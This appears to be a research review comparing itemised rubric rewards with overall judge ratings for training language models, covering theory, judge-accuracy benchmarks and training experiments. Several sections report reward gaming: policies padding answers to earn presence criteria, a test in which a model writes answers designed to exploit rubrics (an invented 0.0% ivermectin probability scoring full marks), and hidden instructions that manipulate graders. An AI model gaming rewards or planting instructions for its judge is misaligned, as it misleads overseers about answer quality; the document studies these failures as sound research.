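The standard training objective maximises the proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Because the multiplier is exponential, the trained policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, and the order of mediocre answers has little effect.

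Zhang and colleagues make this exact by replacing quality with rank. Each answer from the starting policy has a true rank between 0 and 1, uniformly distributed, and a function f turns the true rank into a proxy rank, which is also uniform. The KL divergence then depends only on β. The trained policy's expected true rank, which is also its win rate against the starting policy, is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

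Here u is an answer's proxy rank and f⁻¹(u) is its true rank. The formula gives these win rates for a perfect proxy, one that reverses the order of the better half of answers, and one that reverses the worse half:

| β | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

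With the proxy reward that misgrades the top answers, true quality rises and then falls almost back to where it began, which is the usual over-optimisation curve. The proxy that makes equally large mistakes on the bottom answers barely reduces true quality under strong optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward can misgrade most answers and still train a model well, provided it orders the best ones correctly.

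The theorem leaves out the biases that worry people most. Because f depends only on true rank, two equally good answers always get the same proxy score, but a real judge may score them differently because one is longer or sounds more confident. The theorem also allows no ties, which are common with yes/no rubrics. It gives no reason to prefer itemised scores, since an overall rating that orders excellent answers correctly would work just as well.

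A separate argument for rubrics concerns how a reward learns to distinguish excellent answers. It needs examples of them, which the starting policy rarely produces. Developers can take examples from stronger models, but a reward model trained on these may learn the stronger models' style instead of their substance. Zhang and colleagues argue that written criteria avoid this by restricting the reward to features that matter. However, a coarse rubric gives excellent and very good answers the same score.

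The proposed remedy is to refine the rubric until it separates strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt. It then receives the current rubric and two strong answers, identifies how the answers differ, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture the difference. In the iterative version, the two answers from a candidate pool that score highest on the rubric become the next pair, and the process repeats.

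In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds a 2-point criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and a 1-point criterion for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

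### What the refined rubrics achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on general, medical and financial prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge each criterion. They refined the rubrics using pairs of answers from a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a "great" model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a diverse pool written by 16 leading models. They then used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the starting model. For medicine, they also trained policies with a conventional learned reward model, which gives the whole answer one score.

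| Training signal | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% |
| Imitation of the great model's answers | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| Learned reward model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 | – |
| Learned reward model, pairs from the great model | 22.4% | 0.280 | – |
| Learned reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 | – |
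| Rubric written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Rubric refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Rubric refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Rubric refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Refinement clearly helped. But the unrefined rubric's medical win rate was 9 percentage points lower than the best learned reward model's, and their HealthBench results were roughly equal. Itemising alone therefore gave no advantage in this experiment, and the gain came from information about what separates strong answers.

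The comparison also favours the refined rubrics in some ways. The most refined ones drew on 16 leading models, while the reward models were trained on pairs from at most two. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, which may suit a policy trained on rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the reward models' training pairs and chose the winners, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, to isolate the effect of refinement from disagreements between models. They didn't train any policy on a prompted judge's overall rating, although that would have been the most direct test of itemising.

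For pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs. It was 47.9% with the diverse pairs, even though those rubrics trained the better policy. For pairs from the weaker starting model, agreement rose only from 66.2% to between 67% and 70%. Ties counted as errors, which partly explains why agreement on strong answers stayed below half.

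In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on rubrics refined iteratively with diverse answers declined only late in training. So policies do over-optimise checklist rewards, and better criteria can delay this. The runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they can't show whether policies trained on an overall score would have declined sooner.

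Shen and colleagues later trained some policies with this recipe and others with direct preference judgements from gpt-oss-120B, without a rubric. On BiGGen Bench, a general test with criteria for each question, Qwen3-4B scored 78.6% with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 78.5% with the direct judgements, up from 77.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3% with the rubrics and 66.3% with the direct judgements, compared with 67.0% before training. The two methods gave nearly the same results, but none of these policies improved much.

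Even a well-refined rubric may not stay useful as the policy improves. Yazdani and colleagues borrow item response theory from educational testing, where each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A criterion that nearly every answer passes, or nearly every answer fails, does little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Yazdani and colleagues prove that if two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points extracts the most information at every quality level. However, their model assumes that only an answer's quality links the verdicts on it, so a judge's liking for the answer as a whole would count as quality.

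### A fixed price for every criterion

The main argument against additive rubrics, which holds even if the judge makes no mistakes, is that they reward a given improvement on a criterion by the same amount however hard it is to achieve and whatever else the answer contains. Without penalties, the expected coverage score is the weighted average of the probabilities that the policy's answer meets each criterion, so raising one of those probabilities by 0.1 always adds 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight.

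*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this argument to medicine. If all criteria have equal weight, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same reward as a reminder to drink water. A small model can already write the reminder in one sentence, but it can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed for the decision. A policy trained to maximise this reward should therefore learn to include such reminders first.

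GRPO can strengthen this pull, because it learns only from differences within a group of answers. If the policy meets a hard criterion in 1% of its answers, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success, so most groups provide no signal about that criterion. If it meets a criterion half the time, nearly every group will contain both successes and failures.

The same paper tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the additive reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and still receive a much higher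 reward. Grouping the same criteria removed the gain from naming an item, which suggests that summing the criteria creates the incentive.

Judge errors lower some criteria's effective weights more than others'. Fan and colleagues measured how this affects rankings, using pairs in which one answer truly met more criteria than the other. Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly when the judge's uneven sensitivity to different criteria favoured the better answer, and 86% when it favoured the worse one.

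A reasonable objection is that the policy may just earn the easy points first, since once it meets every easy criterion, it can earn more reward only by meeting the hard ones. This objection holds only if training continues long enough and meeting the easy criteria doesn't damage something the rubric leaves unmeasured.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have also analysed this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

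In the model, an employer chooses a pay rate for each measured result, and a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. When only basic skills can be measured, the best pay rate for them depends on

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on it. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best pay rate for the measured task falls, possibly to zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises.

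In their best-known case, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to be careful and helpful, but can measure only whether the work is on time. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would move all the builder's attention to the measured task. The proof assumes the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide that work as the homeowner wishes.

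The analogy fits training fairly well. A model that already follows instructions gives reasonable answers without further reward, much like the builder on a fixed wage. Training on a rubric rewards some qualities, and others may get worse as a result. A policy doesn't get tired, but answers have a length limit and readers have limited patience, so improving one quality can still weaken another. The risk depends on whether the listed qualities compete with the unlisted ones. Working out the right diagnosis probably improves the whole answer, while adding eight more facts may make the advice the reader needs harder to find.

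The analogy also gives an argument for overall ratings. In the economic model, noisy measurement is a drawback because workers dislike risky pay. That concern doesn't apply to a policy, and training can average out noise over many updates. A noisy rating that covers the whole answer could therefore be a better reward than precise verdicts on part of it, provided the rating has no bias that the policy can exploit.

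### Good contents can be listed, mistakes can't

Rubrics are likely to miss more bad features than good ones, which makes their incomplete coverage a bigger problem than if they missed both equally. A physician can list most of what an answer about a baby's fever should include, but nobody can list everything it should leave out, such as an invented clinic, a wrong dose of an unrelated drug or a long digression on the history of thermometers. This is consistent with Shan and Shao's report that presence criteria carried about nine-tenths of the rubric weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

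Presence criteria also encourage longer answers. Adding a paragraph can meet another criterion, and it rarely makes the answer fail one it already met unless the new text contradicts the old. So unless an absence criterion applies, an answer with added text scores at least as well as the original. The needless high-risk test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not lower the score because no criterion penalised it.

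Refining rubrics with excellent answers may not fix the problem. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes made during refinement, the largest category, at 16.7%, was requiring explicit statements or justifications. New penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and came more often from comparing pairs of good answers than pairs of great ones. Leading models seldom make crude mistakes, so comparing their answers leads to few rules against the crude mistakes that a small policy may often make during training.

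### Overall ratings have hidden prices

In principle, an overall rating need not give each feature of an answer a fixed amount of credit. A judge can give no credit for hydration advice if the answer fails to mention urgent care, and it can penalise a fault that nobody predicted. But the judge's weights are hidden and may vary from one answer to the next. Its biases also affect the rating, so a judge that favours long answers rewards length just as a list of presence criteria does.

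In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 models had similar agreement with human scores on the Portuguese essays, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. New model versions shifted severity by up to 133 points. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so constant severity wouldn't affect it, but preferences for particular kinds of answer would. Correcting for severity didn't remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

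A rubric-guided holistic score may combine the strengths of both approaches, because the judge doesn't have to add points for trivial details as it would with a fixed sum. It may also combine their weaknesses, since the rubric can be incomplete and the judge can still be biased. The theory doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to different expectations, so experiments can help to separate them:

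- On fixed answers that no policy has optimised, good criteria should make a judge more accurate, with the largest gains for weak judges. Extra criteria should help less and less if their errors are correlated, and poorly chosen ones may make the judge worse.
- In training, a stronger judge should reduce false credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. It should do little about faults that the rubric omits, so a judge without a rubric may still prefer the untrained policy.
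- If compensation between criteria causes the harm, changing how the same criteria are combined should improve quality. If missing criteria cause it, regrouping alone should change little, and adding the missing ones should help.
- The two kinds of reward should fail in recognisably different ways. Policies trained on coverage scores should produce long answers packed with the details that each prompt's rubric is likely to contain. Policies trained on overall ratings should adopt habits that please a particular judge on many prompts, and much of their apparent improvement should disappear under a judge with different tastes.
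- Criteria that separate excellent answers should delay over-optimisation more than criteria that separate mediocre ones. If itemising has an advantage of its own, it should remain when the overall judge receives the same reference answers and expert knowledge.

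## Judges compared on fixed answers

In the simplest experiments on rubrics, a judge rates existing answers with and without written criteria, and researchers count how often it prefers the better answer in each case. These tests require no model training, so they take little compute, and researchers can change the criteria while keeping the answers and the judge the same.

### Damaged medical answers

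Gunjal and colleagues ran such a test alongside their training experiments. HealthBench includes an ideal answer approved by clinicians for 4,203 of its 5,000 conversations. The team had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worse versions of these answers, for example by leaving out a warning, replacing specific advice with generalities, inserting a subtle error or making the tone dismissive. After checking by hand that the new versions were worse, the team kept 3,027 pairs. Judges of several sizes then rated each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric for the question. A judge got a pair right if it gave the approved answer the higher rating.

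Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and small judges gained the most. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer also helped, but less than rubrics based on one.

The design probably favours rubrics, because many of o3's edits removed or blurred specific content, and a list of required content helps a judge detect that. HealthBench's reference answers are also the approved answers that the judge was supposed to prefer, so the reference-based rubrics were probably written from them. The smaller gain from rubrics written without a reference is therefore better evidence that rubrics help. In both rubric conditions, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall rating, so the test supports giving a judge written criteria but doesn't show whether judging each one separately and adding up the verdicts would help.

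### Criteria from models and from people

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *RubricBench*, from 1,147 pairs of answers in existing preference datasets. They chose pairs with complex instructions, faulty reasoning or misleading surface features. In some pairs, for example, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose the better answer with no criteria, with model-written criteria, and with the annotators' criteria.

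| Judge | No criteria | Model's criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored so low without criteria partly because the team deliberately kept pairs that expose the weaknesses of holistic judges, so criteria would help less on ordinary answers than the table suggests. Comparing the two kinds of criteria is more informative. Model-written criteria added less than 7 percentage points for six of the seven judges, while human criteria added another 22 to 28 points for all seven.

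The model-written lists were often long, but they included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of their items matched no human criterion. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per pair and 85.3% with eight.

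In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to ask for the rate. The model's criteria check the arithmetic on whatever rate the answer assumes, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks.

Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria at all. Chen and colleagues report that, in work by Shen and colleagues, simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a test of judges on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. How a model writes the criteria also matters when the score is a plain sum. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same judge and scoring rule for every set of rubrics, and average accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 77.1% depending on how the rubrics were written. Adversarially repaired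 rubrics gave the highest accuracy.

### When a generated checklist helps

TICK, one of the best-known checklist methods, uses a model to turn each instruction into two to eight yes/no questions. Cook and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, found that these checklists improved judges' agreement with people. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested TICK's prompt and five other ways of writing checklists. Each of eight judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, evaluated every case ten times. When given a checklist, a judge answered its items before giving a verdict.

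Checklists usually helped judges choose between two answers. On 885 pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, although small judges improved only slightly with one. The results were less clear when judges rated single answers from 1 to 5. For at least seven of the eight judges, some types of checklist beat having none and others did worse, and the best type varied from judge to judge.

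Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges compared pairs of answers, and in none when they rated single answers.

This matters for training because most rubric rewards rate each answer by itself. But the test of single ratings was weak, because it had only 250 answers and the experts' ratings correlated with each other at just 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The researchers examined checklist items that had moved a judge away from the experts' ratings and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Some of the apparent failures may therefore reflect inconsistent human ratings.

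### What the criteria require and how the judge applies them

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of written criteria from the effect of judging item by item. Judges marked reports as pass or fail in a test called Recon-72. The researchers varied the content, number and format of the criteria. The format was either a yes/no list, a paragraph for the judge to apply as a whole, or a set of checks each rated from 1 to 5. The content of the criteria made a large difference, while the format and the choice of judge mattered little.

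The judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports when using a hand-written checklist, but at most 4.2% when using a model-written one. Of the model-written items that correct reports failed, nearly all required content that didn't belong in the reports, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A coverage score would still give a correct report credit for the items it met, but it would also reward a policy for adding unwanted recommendations.

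Without any criteria or an instruction to check for completeness, the judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports that had missed a finding (75.0% for Claude Opus, 83.3% for Claude Haiku and 100% for Claude Sonnet).

*RubricBench* reports a similar result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the same human criteria under three judging procedures. Its accuracy was 80.6% with CheckEval, which scores an answer by its share of yes verdicts, and 83.0% and 85.3% with the other two. These differences are small compared with the 27 points the model gained when human criteria replaced model-written ones. On fixed answers, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the criteria require, and little from judging them separately.

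Even with good criteria, a judge left to weigh them itself can let lesser merits make up for a failed requirement. In one *RubricBench* case, the criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers failed a firm requirement to name a real NFL quarterback, and the judge chose the one that met four of the five items.

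### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Rubrics can also fail when people do the grading. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision, completeness and similar features. They recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers on a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair.

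The pairwise choices favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. Combining the lawyers' judgements on each task made the difference look much larger, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one answer. The rubrics did poorly partly because answers of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Eight language models that graded the same tasks also did better with comparisons.

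Much of the lawyers' advantage may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers ran 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share would reduce the 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This correction would be too large if longer legal answers are in fact better, for instance because they cover more exceptions.

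The lawyers without a rubric also saw two answers side by side, while the others scored each answer alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a single overall rating beats a rubric. Judges can also use a rubric when comparing answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites work on US exams in which this method matched using the rubric to score each answer alone.

### Answers written to exploit a rubric

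Most of these tests use answers that nobody wrote with the rubric in mind. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested what happens when a model tries to exploit the criteria. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a few documents and demands a conclusion that the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
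2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest one on the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the designed answer against a separate list of what the evidence allows an honest answer to claim.

A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer breaks those limits and scores at least as high as the honest one.

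In one task, the user demands an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no trials of prevention, so they support no such number. But the rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if the absence of trials proved that the probability was zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

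The researchers tested rubrics written by 11 models on 150 of the tasks. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Telling Opus 5 to write rubrics that rewarded faithful use of the evidence cut its rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22%. Rubrics based on the lists of allowed claims were never exploited, which is unsurprising because the final check used the same lists.

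The exact rates are uncertain, because when Qin and colleagues changed only the model that did the final check, the share of exploited rubrics in the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores went from 33% to as high as 76%. The main results include no holistic judge, so they can't show whether an overall rating would have been harder to exploit. Opus 5 could also read the rubric, whereas a policy has to learn from its rewards what rubrics tend to contain. But the ivermectin case shows a problem that a more accurate judge wouldn't solve, because the judge applied the rubric correctly and the rubric was wrong.

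Instructions hidden inside an answer can also manipulate the judge directly. According to *SoK*, these attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time, averaged across several rubric-based graders. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that rubrics make judges more accurate on standard answers but less accurate on adversarial ones.

### Accurate judges and useful rewards

A more accurate judge doesn't always make a better reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests scoring methods, including specialised reward models such as ArmoRM, on RewardBench, which measures how often a method ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one.

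| RewardBench category | Checklist score | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning | 88.5% | 97.3% |

Another reward model, Skywork, beat the checklists on Chat Hard (89.9%), Safety (93.0%) and Reasoning (98.1%). For this test, the checklists came from the instructions alone, without the failed answers that the method normally uses.

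The safety score may be weak because a checklist based on a harmful request tends to list what the user asked for, so a proper refusal fails most of it. In *RubricBench*, judges with model-written criteria chose correctly in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, well below chance, compared with 89% to 95% with human-written criteria.

Yet training on the checklist scores improved a policy on all five benchmarks the team used, while the two reward models gave mixed results. On tests of following detailed instructions, both raised its score on InFoBench but lowered its average on IFEval. Skywork did produce the better policy on two tests of general conversation. Viswanathan and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts its value in training.

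One reason is that an accuracy test measures how often a judge errs on ordinary answers, whereas training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common. Suppose a judge gives every answer 0.5, except for one flawed kind that it wrongly gives 1.0, and that one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is of this kind. A test on 1,000 answers would contain about one of them, so the flaw would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. But the standard training objective multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), so the flawed kind would make up 13% of the trained policy's answers at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. Random mistakes, by contrast, lower a judge's measured accuracy but largely cancel out over many updates.

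The answers in these tests also differ from those in training. In Gunjal and colleagues' test, judges had to tell an approved answer from a deliberately damaged copy, while GRPO compares several attempts by the same policy, which may be nearly equal in quality. As training continues, the policy's answers move further from those in a fixed test set. Researchers have to keep checking the judge on new answers from the policy to find out whether its accuracy lasts.

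## Models trained on itemised and on overall scores

Researchers can compare rewards most directly by training copies of the same model, one on each reward, and keeping everything else equal. Any difference between the finished models should then come from the reward. Several teams have included an overall rating in such comparisons, and the later results are much less favourable to itemised criteria than the early ones.

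### Five rewards for medical and scientific answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, with GRPO for 300 steps. GPT-4o-mini scored 16 answers to each prompt in one of five ways:

- a plain rating from 1 to 10
- a rating against a reference answer (the reference rating)
- the share met of four generic criteria, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, that were the same for every prompt
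- the weighted sum of verdicts on the prompt's own rubric
- a rubric-guided holistic score from 1 to 10

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the scientific ones on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The rubric-guided holistic score did best overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead over the reference rating was small. Generic criteria did worse than specific ones, which the team attributes to generic criteria missing what each prompt requires.

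The best reward in this experiment therefore uses written criteria but doesn't add up separate verdicts. Its prompt tells the judge to "consider all rubrics holistically" and return a single number, as the plain rating does. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums offer more control but can be brittle. Their result supports showing the judge a rubric, but not scoring the items one by one and adding them up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests this itemised scoring against one overall score.

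### What a rubric adds to a reference answer

A second experiment can separate the effect of the rubric from that of the information in the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations as a test set, HealthBench-1k, and trained on about 3,500 of the others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison were holistic scores guided by a rubric.

| HealthBench-1k score | No reference answer | With reference answer |
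|---|---|---|
| **No rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Model-written rubric** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom-right cell, the model that wrote the rubric could see the reference answer, and the judge saw only the rubric. Training with rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, and training to imitate expert answers without a reward gave 20.4%.

The best rubric, which was written with a reference answer, adds 12.0 points to a plain rating. A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one adds 8.1. Using both adds much less than the sum of these gains, presumably because both give the judge information about what a good answer should contain. For a judge that already has the reference answer, the rubric adds 4.2 points.

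Small differences in this experiment mean little. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 35.9% run. If repeating a run can move the score by 1.3 points, the 1.1-point gap between physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is not evidence of a real difference. The paper says that even the weakest rubric reward significantly surpasses the reference rating, but the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%.

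A rubric could also help by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers and trained a policy with each set. GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best score, 34.2%, and even those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 31.9%. Rubrics from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, gave 32.7%, almost 9 points more than training on its plain ratings. A stronger model's knowledge can't explain that gain, so it is the paper's best evidence that writing criteria down helps in itself.

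Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, found a much smaller benefit from rubrics when the judge had a reference answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, mainly on science questions. One policy learned from ratings against a reference answer and another from rubrics based on the same kind of reference. On average across six tests, the model scored 65.9 before this training, the reference-rating policy 69.2 and the rubric policy 69.6.

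The rubric policy led by 0.6 to 1.7 points on the three tests that use rubrics. The reference-rating policy led by 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 2.0 on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with fixed answers. The paper's main text and appendix differ on whether the judge scored each criterion or gave one overall score, so the experiment can't show whether itemising matters. It does suggest that turning a reference answer into a rubric adds little on average.

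### Checklists against the same judge without one

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. They sampled two answers to each prompt, used different scoring methods to pick the better one, and trained a policy with DPO on the preferences from each method.

The checklist method scored each item separately, with help from small programs. The closest comparison used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and almost the same prompt, but no checklist. The judge rated each answer 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the ratings. In another version, the judge rated every answer on four fixed principles (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty). The remaining preferences came from two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

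| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Same judge, four principles | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
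| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench figures are the share of constraints met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general conversation by comparing a model's answers with another model's.

Only the checklist policy improved on all five tests, but some of its gains were small. On IFEval's strictest measure, the percentage of prompts where a model follows every instruction exactly, its score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

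On AlpacaEval, Skywork's policy scored 44.8 and the checklist policy 36.2. Longer answers explain part of this lead, which narrowed to 41.5 against 37.1 after AlpacaEval's correction for length. With that correction, the policies trained on ArmoRM's preferences (38.1) and on the four principles (38.7) also scored higher than the checklist policy. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions, but not for general conversation.

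The policy trained with the plain judge scored below the starting model on every test in the table, and 2.9 to 8.0 points below the checklist policy. In one of the paper's examples, the judge without a checklist gave an average of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumbled one that it scored 0 with a checklist. If the plain judge gives many answers full marks, its preferences carry little information and those that remain may reflect noise or bias, which could explain the policy's poor results.

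Skywork had the opposite problem in another example, where it gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense". The judge with a checklist scored them almost equally.

The checklist policy's advantage over the plain judge's policy could come from the programs, from the failed answers that the team used to write the checklists, or from the checklists themselves. The programs account for only part of the difference. On FollowBench's stricter measure, the share of cases with every constraint met, the checklist policy scored 75.3 with the programs and 73.8 without them, while the plain judge's policy scored 70.3.

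Using failed answers to write the checklists also mattered. When the checklists were written from the instructions alone, the policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, 84.3 on InFoBench and 82.5 on FollowBench. It still beat the policy trained on the plain judge's preferences on all three, so even a checklist that the judge's own model had written from the instruction made the judge's preferences more useful. But compared with the starting model, it was clearly better only on InFoBench and slightly worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

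### A plain judge wins on HealthBench

Li, Bao and colleagues got a different result on HealthBench in *ARES* (2026). They used models to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and an average of 11 weighted criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same data with four different rewards, using Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Mean of four other tests | Mean of all seven |
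|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| Comparison with reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 56.5 | 46.3 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 52.7 |

The four other tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Li, Bao and colleagues emphasise the average over all seven tests, on which the specific rubric scores highest, 3.2 points above the plain judge. But IFEval accounts for about 93% of that lead. Without it, the averages for the four rewards range from 52.1 to 52.8, with the generic rubric slightly ahead.

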